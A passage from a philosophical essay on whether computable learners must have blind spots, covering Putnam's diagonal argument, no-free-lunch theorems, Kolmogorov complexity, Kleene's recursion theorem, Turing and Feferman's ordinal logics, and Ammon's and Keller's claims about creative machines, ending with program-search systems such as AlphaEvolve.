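Putnam's argument shows that no program can compute these predictions, because every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. The practical obstacle is again the halting problem, since we can't always tell whether a program that has matched the data so far will ever produce another bit. Running more programs for longer gives better and better lower bounds on the probability of each string. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimated ratio may rise or fall at any stage,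 so we never know how close it is to the true value.

Someone who wants to use the method must therefore decide when to stop and accept the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, the whole procedure is computable and no longer universal. If no program can make it, anyone who works by computation cannot use the method.

Some researchers still treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that machine learning should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this advice has almost no content. There are infinitely many universal machines, and with a suitable choice of machine and time limit, any computable predictor counts as an approximation. Each approximation also loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. He concludes that no universal prediction method exists, and that every usable learner needs an *inductive bias*, assumptions that make it prefer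 some patterns over others that fit the same data.

This is good support for premise 3. But learners can still cover an enormous range of patterns, as we can see if we limit how long a pattern takes to compute.

### Patterns with a time limit

Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program produces the *n*th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all but finitely many *n*. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards outputs that are too short or disagree with the data, then predicts the next bit of the first remaining output. Eventually the search includes a correct program, the data eliminate the wrong programs ahead of it, and all later predictions are right.

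The limit of 2ⁿ steps allows about 10⁹⁰ steps for the 300th bit, far more than any computer could carry out. A similar predictor also works with a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that some predictor that always halts can learn a whole class of computable functions if and only if a single computable time limit covers every function in the class, again with finitely many exceptional inputs for each function. Zeugmann and Zilles prove this theorem in their survey. Every computable function falls within some computable limit, but no single computable limit covers them all. Every such predictor therefore misses some slower pattern, which another predictor with a higher limit can learn.

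A predictor can learn this way with few errors. Suppose the correct program is one of 1,024 candidates that all halt. If the predictor follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each error eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 errors. Bārzdiņš and Freivalds extended the idea to an endless list, where the number of errors grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the correct program's position. However, the computing time is enormous because the predictor has to run all the candidates.

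### Probabilities for mathematical statements

A modern descendant of Carnap's project assigns probabilities to the sentences of a mathematical language. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take two aims from Putnam. The first is that the language should be able to state scientific hypotheses, which they think requires at least the arithmetic of whole numbers. The second is that the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

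They show that these aims conflict under modest conditions. Suppose everything that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove must have probability 1, and probabilities must add in the normal way for statements that the axioms prove incompatible. No program can compute such probabilities. If one could, we could go through all arithmetical statements in order, accepting each one or its negation and keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. A program could then list a consistent theory that settles every arithmetical statement, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

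Some probability functions that meet the conditions are computable "in the limit", meaning that a program can give estimates that eventually approach the right value, but nobody can tell how far off they are at any moment. Mercier and colleagues think this is as useless to finite beings as no procedure at all. They leave open how to define a computable probability function that learns logical relations gradually, without having to know them all from the start.

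They do not discuss *logical induction*, a 2016 algorithm by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that does something close to this. Each day, the algorithm gives mathematical statements prices between 0 and 1, which serve as probabilities. It sets these prices so that no trader following a fast program could make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a limited amount.

If a fast program generates an endless series of provable statements, their prices, which serve as probabilities, approach 1 as the series goes on, even when the proofs are too long to find in time. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying the statements cheaply. The prices on a given day may be inconsistent with one another and form proper probabilities only in the limit, so the algorithm can be computable without contradicting the theorem of Mercier and colleagues. It is far too slow for practical use,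 and like Legg's time-limited predictor, it handles only patterns that programs can exploit within a limited time.

### Harrington's universal learner

The logician Leo Harrington found a single learner that succeeds on *every* computable function if we allow each guess to be wrong on finitely many inputs. John Case and Carl Smith published the result in 1983, and Case and colleagues include it in their summary of the field.

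After *n* examples, the learner returns a program that works as follows. Given an input *x*, it tests the first *n* programs in the list of all programs, allowing *x* steps for each example. It picks the first one that reproduces all *n* examples within that limit, runs it on *x* and returns the output. If none does, it returns 0.

The returned program chooses between candidates only when it receives an input, and a larger input gives the candidates more time. Suppose program 500 is the first correct program on the list. Once there are enough examples, each of the 499 earlier programs gives a wrong value or no value on some example. For every sufficiently large *x*, program 500 has time to finish the test, so the answer is right. Errors are possible only on the finitely many smaller inputs.

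This does not contradict Gold's theorem, because the learner may keep changing its guess and every guess may contain errors. Case and colleagues observe that a learner that needs infinitely many different programs will return longer and longer ones. One of their replies is that humanity may go extinct before the programs become too large to handle.

A more serious weakness is that Harrington's learner can't be relied on for prediction. It covers every computable function, but its errors can always fall on the next item. As more examples arrive, the test takes longer, so the range of inputs with possible errors may move ahead of the data forever. For some computable functions this must happen. If it never did, we could build a computable function by adding zeros until the current guess correctly gives 0 for the next value, making that value 1 instead, and repeating. The guesses would then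 be wrong about the next value infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

### What a blind spot costs, and who would produce one

Computing a predictor's nemesis takes about as long as running the predictor, so a fast predictor has blind spots that can be computed quickly. The frequency rule's nemesis, for example, requires only keeping a count and reversing one bit at each step. For Legg's time-limited predictor, the 50th bit of the nemesis alone could take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. The predictor is equally slow, so it could not make the prediction either.

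An adversary with a copy of a fast predictor could generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, even as the predictor runs. Opponents in games, fraudsters and financial traders all have reasons to act against a prediction. If the predictor makes random choices that the adversary cannot see, the adversary can stop it from doing better than coin tossing but cannot make it fail every time.

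Natural processes do not usually depend on what a predictor outputs, so they have no special tendency to produce a sequence that defeats it. They can still do so by accident. For example, day and night alternate, and alternation defeats the frequency rule. Such accidents become less likely as the predictor learns more sequences. If it learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, its blind spots all have complexity above *n*. If it learns every sequence computable within a time limit, its blind spots all take longer than that to compute.

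Nature might also produce sequences that no program generates. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Keller's argument, however, concerns only computable regularities. Legg's predictor eventually learns any pattern that a computer can generate within his time limit, whether nature or an adversary produces it. Practical systems give up that guarantee to run faster, so their blind spots can include patterns that take little computation to generate.

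## What do the no-free-lunch theorem and the limits of compression add?

People who doubt that any learner can be general often cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*. David Wolpert published one for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search problems in 1997. According to both, all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorems rest on an assumption that Putnam's and Gold's results do not need, though they sound stronger because they imply that no learner does better than random guessing on that average.

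### A case with eight labellings

Suppose there are three inputs, each labelled "yes" or "no". A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. The table compares a learner that repeats the second label with one that guesses the opposite, over all eight possible labellings.

| First two labels | Third label | Repeat the last label | Reverse the last label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | right | wrong |
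| yes, yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes, no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no | no | right | wrong |
| no, yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes | no | wrong | right |
| no, no | yes | wrong | right |
| no, no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule can do better or worse. The labellings come in pairs that agree on the first two labels and differ on the third. A learner sees the same data for both labellings in a pair, so it makes the same guess for both and is right for exactly one.

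Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, in general, with *n* inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* labels seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data. Exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these assign a given label to a given unseen input. Each label is equally common, so the data carry no information about the unseen inputs. The theorem for search is similar. If someone is looking for the highest of many hidden values, and every assignment of values counts equally, the values already found give no information about where to look next.

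This count does not depend on computability. A program can compute any labelling of finitely many inputs by storing it as a table, and the count is the same however the learner arrives at its guess. Wolpert's retrospective, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), treats two scientists as learning algorithms and finds no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's. The theorem therefore does not support Keller's claim that people have something algorithms lack.

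Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that the theorems cover only rules that determine a conclusion from the data alone, and people may not reason that way. But other knowledge could help a person guess the third label only if some labellings were more likely than others, and then an algorithm with the same knowledge could also beat chance.

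### What equal weighting assumes

Repeating the last label is a good strategy if neighbouring inputs usually share a label. The theorem rules out that pattern by giving all eight labellings the same weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate how extreme equal weighting is. Even after a sequence of one million 1s, the next item is as likely to be 0 as 1.

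Most labellings of a large set of inputs have no pattern to find. We can show this by counting programs. A labelling of *n* inputs with yes or no is a string of *n* bits, and there are 2ⁿ such strings. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* − *k* bits, and each outputs at most one string. So the share of strings that any program can shorten by *k* bits or more is less than

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ = 1 / 2ᵏ⁻¹

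Fewer than 1 labelling in 524,288 can be shortened by even 20 bits, whether it covers a hundred inputs or a million.

Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance also compresses them, because we can store the classifier and a short list of corrections in place of the labels. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way. For a million random yes/no labels, any classifier with a 10,000-bit description almost certainly has an average log loss of about 0.99 or more, compared with 1 for guessing fifty-fifty. Only a classifier with a description long enough to store many of the labels could do much better.

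Rao, Gordon and Spears objected in 1995 that equal weighting defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it, and that no learner does better than any other if we average over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average only repeats the assumption of equal weighting at a higher level. They think Wolpert must justify equal weighting and has not done so.

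Even without any weighting, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. This weaker claim is close to Keller's premise 3, but Putnam's proof already establishes a version of it. The no-free-lunch theorem adds only the claim about averages, and we can learn little from that claim about a world that has patterns.

### Where a learner's bias comes from

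If some labellings are more likely than others, a learner can succeed by having the right inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald separate the learning method from the bias that someone supplies to it. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a set of candidate hypotheses. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it receives.

Their main example is *cross-validation*, which trains several candidate methods on part of the data, tests them on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most. Wolpert held that neither has more formal justification than the other. But if the examples are independent draws from one source, cross-validation approaches the best candidate as data accumulate, and its opposite approaches the worst. For a simple version that trains on one half of the data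 and tests on the other, Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that

expected error ≤ expected error of the best candidate + √(ln *m* / *n*)

where *m* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of examples. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the extra error is at most 2.6 percentage points. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because all the candidates may be bad.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests that an AI able to choose among many algorithms would not be subject to the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorems would still apply. Someone has to choose the set of algorithms, and that set and the rule for choosing between them make up one larger learner. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help this learner with the next one if every series of problems counts equally.

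The same limits apply to evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the original population contained all functions equally, only 1 survivor in 19 returns a fourth, new input unchanged, which is no better than chance. Selection helps with new inputs only if the population was biased at the start, as it would be if simple mechanisms arose more often than complicated ones. So human learners also depend on a bias that experience alone could not have produced.

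Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their defence of learning methods does not justify the bias. The question of how to justify it leads back to David Hume's problem of how past experience can justify any expectation about the future. They add that neural networks are a hard case because it is difficult to separate the method from the model.

### Do real data and neural networks favour simple patterns?

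Goldblum and colleagues began their experiments by compressing two standard datasets with bzip2, a common compression program, before and after shuffling each at random. A collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393.2 megabytes in its original order, but only to 836.7 megabytes when shuffled. A collection of recorded speech shrank to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled. Shuffling keeps the contents and destroys their order, so much of the saving must have come from patterns in the order. If all possible datasets were equally likely, data would almost never compress this well.

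They then tested whether a network's bias is useful outside the field it was designed for. They turned each entry in tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into a pixel and trained small image-recognition networks on the results. These networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. That was not true of these images, but the networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

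Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the length of its shortest formula increased. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of text, so its preference might have come entirely from training. The researchers therefore generated 100-bit strings with two versions of its predecessor, GPT-2, one trained and one with random initial settings. They measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the string when repeated.

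| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tossing | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

With 100,000 strings from each source, chance cannot explain the difference between coin tossing and the untrained models. But the difference is less than 0.4, compared with about 37 to 52 after training. The untrained models showed a clearer preference for simple patterns in 10-bit strings. On this measure, most of the preference in longer strings came from the training data.

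These models date from 2019 and 2020, and later work has looked for the built-in bias more directly. In a 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. According to Sterkenburg, they estimated each function's complexity with a standard compression method and found that its probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus that complexity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a bias, arguing that the standard technique of keeping a network's weights small already strongly favours functions with short programs.

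It is harder to explain why favouring simple functions should lead to good predictions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) starts from a 2017 experiment in which image networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, yet predicted well when trained on the real labels. Since the networks can represent patternless labellings, any explanation of their success has to account for why they learn good functions when more than one function fits the data. The usual answer is that they learn simple ones. But no theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction, and which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

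An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows the difficulty. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it always returns its input, so it would return 0 for 0. But the function *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, also fits the data and returns 9 for 0. This second function looks contrived to us, but it could have the shorter description in some programming languages.

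Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length relative to all the information a learner already has, including its software and languages. They prove that a predictor can then do much better than their ideal one, a version of Solomonoff's, only if its own code already contains information about the data it predicts. The ideal predictor is uncomputable, but they cite evidence that current AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg and colleagues would still want a reason to think that this bias toward short programs suits the world.

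Whether the bias works matters more to the argument about general intelligence than why it works. The experiments show that networks designed for images can also exploit patterns in tables of data unrelated to images, which we would not expect from the no-free-lunch average. They do not show that such networks can learn every pattern, and Goldblum and colleagues say they cannot be sure their observations will hold for all datasets.

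### Why no program always finds the best compression

In his second argument, from a 2023 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller treats learning as compression. If a program computes a function, a long enough list of the function's values is longer than the program, so finding the program compresses the list. He concludes that every compressor, and hence every learner, has "systematic blind spots", because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

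Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To see why, suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute it. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and output the first whose complexity exceeds 1,000,000. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. The second program consists of the first one, some instructions for the search, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. Suppose it comes to 11,000 bits. It would then output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. If the first program is longer, we can use a larger number, since even very large numbers take few bits to write.

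The same search shows how badly a compressor can fail. Take any compressor that always halts and returns a program for its data, and search for the first string that it cannot reduce to a million bits or fewer. If the compressor and the search instructions take 11,000 bits, together they are an 11,000-bit program for that string. The compressor returns a program more than 90 times as long. By raising the million-bit limit, we can produce infinitely many such strings.

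This is a blind spot in principle, but for most compressors exploiting it would take an absurdly long time. A sensible compressor never makes data much longer, so the first string whose compressed version exceeds a million bits must itself be about a million bits long or more. The search has to go through something like 2^1,000,000 shorter strings to reach it. Putnam's construction is more damaging, because the sequence that defeats a fast predictor is also fast to compute.

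Practical compressors also miss patterns that are quick to compute. For example, bzip2 cannot compress the binary digits of pi, although a short program can calculate them. But this is a practical failure, because a programmer can add a test for the digits of pi.

### Good approximations and missing patterns

Despite uncomputability, a program can eventually find the best compression of any particular string. It can start with a program that simply prints the string, then run all shorter programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and keep the shortest one so far that has output the string and halted. It may never be able to confirm that it has found the shortest program, because some shorter program may still be running.

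A compressor that may keep revising its answer therefore has no blind spot of this kind. Gold's theorem is stronger in this respect, since it applies even to learners that can revise their guesses forever. A compressor is given the whole string, while Gold's learner must find a program that also gets unseen values right. So Keller's argument from compression adds little to his argument from lists of total functions. He himself expects algorithms to find "practically useful approximations" for large sets of problems.

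A compressor can do well without shortening its input. By the counting argument, a compressor that returns every string unchanged comes within 20 bits of the best possible result for all but 1 string in 524,288, apart from a small fixed overhead. Averaged over all strings, leaving the data unchanged is close to optimal, for the same reason that all learners perform equally well on average in the no-free-lunch theorem. Almost all strings have no regularity worth finding, and Keller's definition of general intelligence does not require finding regularities that don't exist.

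The Amazon reviews, like most data that people care about, belong to the tiny minority of strings that compress well. If a compressor fails to find a shorter description of such a string, it may have missed a pattern, and we can prove that it did by producing a shorter program. It is much harder to prove that no shorter program exists. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that any consistent formal theory can prove that a string's complexity exceeds *n* only up to some fixed value of *n*. His proof works like Legg's for predictors. When neither people nor programs can shorten a very long file, it may be impossible to prove that they haven't all missed a pattern.

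## Can a program remove its own blind spots?

Once we know a program's blind spot, we can write a larger program that covers it. Keller and Ammon think that no program can keep growing this way on its own, by applying the diagonal construction to its own text and adding the missing function, even though the construction is mechanical. In his November 2025 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, Keller writes that formal systems "cannot and do not develop", although people can develop them from outside. He compares a program to tourists at a viewpoint, who see the landscape but not the spot they are standing on. From a higher viewpoint they could see that spot, but not the new one under their feet.

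On this view, extending a program requires referring to the whole program, which the program itself cannot do. Keller takes the idea from Ammon, who concluded in a 2013 paper that a program listing only total functions "cannot contain a reference to its own Gödel number", meaning its position in the list of all programs.

### Programs that use their own text

Kleene had proved the opposite in 1938. His *recursion theorem* shows that a program can obtain its own full text and use it in any computation. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, explains it with an imaginary instruction called GetSelf, which gives a program its own text. For example, this program computes factorials:

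1. If the input *x* is 0, output 1.
2. Otherwise, use GetSelf to obtain this program's text.
3. Run that text on *x* − 1, multiply the result by *x*, and output the answer.

Given 3, the program runs itself on 2, then on 1, then on 0, and returns 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. Ordinary programming languages have no such instruction, but Kleene's theorem shows how to get the same effect without it. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives a two-line program in the language Python that prints its own text exactly:

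```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap (%r) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose program T takes two inputs, the text of some program and a number. We want a program R that runs T with R's own text as the first input. R has three parts, A, B and T. Part A outputs the text of B and T. Part B takes that text, constructs the program that outputs it, which is A, and puts A's text in front. The result is R's full text, which T receives as its first input. Hadzilacos also shows that a program can convert any T into the matching R.

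### Adding a program's own diagonal function

A program can apply the diagonal construction to itself. Suppose a program's list begins with its own diagonal function D, followed by the constant functions C1, C2, C3 and so on. For an input *n*, D runs the *n*th program on the list with input *n* and adds 1 to the output. For the input 5, the fifth program is C4, which always outputs 4, so D returns 5. In the same way, D returns its input for every input from 2 upwards. But for the input 1, the first program on the list is D itself, so D keeps restarting itself and never halts.

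The self-reference works, but the list now contains a program, D, that does not always halt. We can repair D by making it return 1 for the input 1. D then returns its input for every number. None of the constant functions does this, so the list has gained a new function. But the diagonal function of the repaired list, with the values 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, is still not on the list.

Ammon's theorem is correct, but his explanation is wrong, because a program can refer to itself as a whole. It cannot list its own diagonal function if it lists only total functions. Ammon gives a better explanation in his 2009 paper, where he notes that adding the diagonal step to a machine produces a different machine. The new machine is still a single program, so the theorem applies to it too, even if it repeats the diagonal step forever.

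Keller is right that the text of an isolated program determines everything it will ever output. This is also true of programs that rewrite their own instructions, because a universal machine can run such a program and keep track of the changes. But a program can be unable to develop without being narrow. The program that runs all programs is fixed in the same sense, and it eventually computes every value of every computable function.

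### Turing's ordinal logics

We can extend formal theories in a similar way. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent, mechanically checkable theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If we trust the theory, we can add its consistency as a new axiom and get a stronger theory. Turing studied how far we can go by repeating such a step without end in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939).

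We can call the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. We can then combine all their axioms into one theory, T_ω, and add the statement that T_ω is consistent to get T_ω+1. The labels ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on are *ordinals*, which continue the counting after all the whole numbers. To list the axioms of T_ω, we need a program that generates the stages below ω. Many programs can do this, and the choice matters. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an *ordinal logic* as a uniform mechanical way of assigning a formal theory to each such description of an ordinal.

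Turing considered statements of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test on any given number. He proved that for every true statement of this form, some description of ω + 1 leads to a theory that proves it. This seems to overcome Gödel's theorem for such statements, but *Truth and Turing* calls the apparent gain in mathematical knowledge "illusory".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows why with a simpler version of the trick. Suppose we want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We write a program that lists the ordinary axioms of arithmetic while checking these even numbers one by one. If it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, it adds the false axiom 0 = 1. Otherwise, it lists only the ordinary axioms.

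Ordinary arithmetic can prove that if this list is consistent, no even number fails. So if we add the axiom "this list is consistent", the statement about primes follows at once. But we have good reason to accept the new axiom only if we know that the program never adds 0 = 1, which is what we wanted to prove. Turing's construction hides the same kind of check in the program that generates the stages below ω, and the proof doesn't depend on the long series of consistency axioms.

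Turing also hoped to reach more complex truths, such as statements that infinitely many numbers have some property. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that Turing's method could not do this, but a stronger one could. At each stage, Feferman added axioms saying that whatever the previous theory proves about any number is true. With these axioms, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage of some path.

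*Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives new proofs of the theorem and works out how many stages are necessary. For example, ω + 1 stages are enough for any true statement of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*…", where a program can check the rest for any given *x*, *y* and *z*. More complex statements need more stages.

The path depends on the statement. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that no single computable path proves every true statement of even the simple kind that Turing considered. If one did, its axioms would form a consistent theory that a program could list, and by Gödel's theorem no such theory proves all of these statements. Feferman proved that some much longer paths eventually prove every arithmetical truth. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such path is "Σ¹₁ definable",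 so no formula of arithmetic can define one and no program can follow one.

So although repeated extension can reach any arithmetical truth, no program can always choose the right extensions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising that a path of extensions is correct is at least as hard as recognising the truth it leads to.

### Ammon's second input

Ammon's solution is to let something outside the program supply what the program cannot choose. His 2009 paper considers systems that are "not isolated from their environment" and can change their own descriptions by interacting with it. He gives the Internet as an example because, for any formal system meant to model it completely, someone can write a program that the system does not cover and put it online.

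Ammon defines a creative system as one that can determine values of functions that no program computes. A program can meet this definition. Although no program solves the halting problem, a program can run other programs and confirm that many of them halt, which determines infinitely many values of an uncomputable function. A stricter definition would require a system to determine every value.

Ammon's 2013 paper tries to meet this standard with a procedure called Q, which keeps a table of programs for total functions. The table is empty at first, and Q accepts two kinds of input:

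- **A place in the table.** Q returns the program stored there. If the place is empty, Q first fills it with a fixed default program.
- **The number of a program that lists only total functions.** Q constructs a program for the diagonal function missing from that list, and stores it in the first empty place.

Suppose we ask Q for places 1 and 5 and get the default program both times. We then give Q the number of a listing program. Q puts the program for the listing program's diagonal function in place 2, and returns it when we ask for that place.

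Ammon argues that no program can compute Q's table. Suppose program *j* computed it. If someone supplied *j* as the second kind of input, Q would add a program that *j* does not list, so *j*'s output would not match the table.

The argument works only if someone supplies *j*. If nobody ever supplies a listing program, Q returns the default program for every place, and a very short program can compute that. If another program supplies the numbers, Ammon accepts that a program can also generate everything Q returns. Neither case violates the theorem, because nobody gives Q the number of the program that describes it. Any uncomputability in the table must come from the series of inputs, not from Q.

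The supplier must also ensure that every listing program it provides lists only total functions, which no program can check in general. Q exceeds the limits of programs only when its supplier has already exceeded them.

In 2009 Ammon wrote that his work should not be seen as refuting Church's thesis, the claim that programs can compute every function that people can calculate by a fixed routine. By 2013 he had concluded that the thesis fails for systems like Q. But he quotes Kleene's view that an algorithm must follow "a set of instructions fixed in advance". By that standard, Q's instructions are an algorithm with outside input, and the combination of Q and an unpredictable supplier is not an algorithm, so Q does not refute the thesis. In 2016 Ammon described the step in physical terms. A system perceives that a program exists, and this causes the system to apply the diagonal construction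 to that program.

### Programs that receive outside input

It still matters whether a program is isolated or connected. Turing's 1939 paper also introduced the *oracle machine*, which can pause during a computation and request a value from an outside source. If a program could produce the source's answers, we could combine that program and the machine into one ordinary program. But if the answers are uncomputable, the machine can compute things that no ordinary program can.

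Outside input can also give a program computable patterns it lacked. For example, if the predictor that follows the more frequent bit can download and run other programs, someone can send it one that perfectly predicts its nemesis sequence, 101010….

Keller's argument about learning machines already applies to every possible set of data, so being connected does not by itself let a system avoid it. A connected system can cover every total computable function only if some inputs would make it return a program that sometimes runs forever.

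Many real systems are like this, because a computer that runs any software it receives may receive a program that never stops. Such a computer is not a good learner, since someone else has to find the right programs for it. But its original code does not determine which patterns it will eventually handle.

People also depend on outside input, including teachers, books, instruments and corrections from others. If the world contains information that no program could generate, a camera or a network connection can bring it to a machine just as the senses bring it to a person. Ammon says that both humans and machines can carry out his procedure.

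Keller goes further in his 2023 essay for Against Professional Philosophy, writing that a conventional AI that a group of programmers controls and modifies can be regarded as "a generally intelligent entity", because the programmers can extend it from outside. This description fits most AI systems in use, since their developers keep correcting and retraining them. Keller would credit the creative part to the humans in the group. But that requires the further claim that people can step outside every formal system, which openness to the world does not establish.

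### A trigger outside the program's control

Keller's proposed AGI also has an outside influence, the separate physical process that triggers the diagonal step at times the program does not control. The timing alone makes little difference. Each trigger turns the current version of the program into the next, and an ordinary program can work out all these versions without knowing when each will appear. If every version lists only total functions, then everything the machine will ever list is on a single computable list. That list has a diagonal function that the machine never reaches, however often the trigger fires.

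The physical process might choose which change to make to the program, as well as when. But if a program can carry out each change, another program can list the results of every finite series of choices. This list again misses some total function, and so does the machine, unless some of the possible changes lead to programs that run forever. Keller accepts that a creative machine would make errors, but an ordinary program that is allowed to make errors can also cover every computable function.

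A machine that copies an endless series of fair coin tosses will, with probability 1, produce an uncomputable series, which no program can generate on its own. Any particular program has zero chance of matching the whole series, and because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, the chance that at least one of them matches it is also zero. Randomness might therefore seem to help a program remove its blind spots.

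In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that fair coin tosses do not let a machine compute any *particular* function that ordinary programs cannot. Suppose that a coin-tossing machine has a 75% chance of producing a certain infinite sequence. To find the tenth bit, an ordinary program can simulate the machine on all possible series of tosses, trying longer and longer series until those with a combined probability above 50% give the same tenth bit. The correct bit must eventually pass this threshold because its probability is at least 75%, and the wrong bit never can because its probability is at most 25%.

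The result holds even if the machine's chance of producing the sequence is tiny, as long as it is above zero. Some finite run of early tosses raises that chance above 75%, and the ordinary program can store that run in its text.

Likewise, no machine using fair coin tosses has any chance above zero of listing all the programs that always halt and nothing else. The exception is a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number, because a machine could work out the digits of that number from longer and longer runs of tosses. But then the coin would contain the uncomputable information from the start. Ordinary random bits can vary a machine's choices and prevent an adversary from predicting them, but they don't provide information about which extensions of its program are correct.

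### Is creativity always slow?

Keller's case against superintelligence depends on the claim that creativity is slow. He thinks computers are fast because their algorithms exploit known regularities, which rule out most possibilities in advance. He argues that a creative step has no such regularities to guide it, because it goes beyond the existing algorithm. The number of possible combinations grows explosively, and the only way to manage this is to experiment with a few pieces of information at a time. He concludes that general intelligence is "slow in principle", in machines as well as people.

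He thinks running many such machines in parallel would not help much, because they would have to communicate in a language as vague as ours. He sees no reason why an AGI should outperform a team of human programmers with the same computing power.

Going beyond a program need not be slow. The diagonal construction produces the text of a missing function almost immediately, without any search. Finding a *useful* extension is much harder. A blind search would be hopeless, because there are about 10³⁰ texts of 100 bits and most useful programs are far longer. But a search can use what worked before, as mathematicians do when they look for a new proof.

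Program-search systems provide a practical test. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a program. It runs the changed versions, scores them automatically, and bases further changes on the best ones. In tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

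AlphaEvolve helped improve the Gemini models it runs on. It made an important operation in their training 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions of suggestions from a weaker language model, while AlphaEvolve could work with thousands. Better models and richer feedback made the search for new programs much faster, which should not happen if nothing guides the search.

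The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in the same month by researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and other institutions, applies the idea to a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and tests each new one on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages. Both systems pass exact programs and test scores from one attempt to the next, so they don't require negotiation in a vague language.

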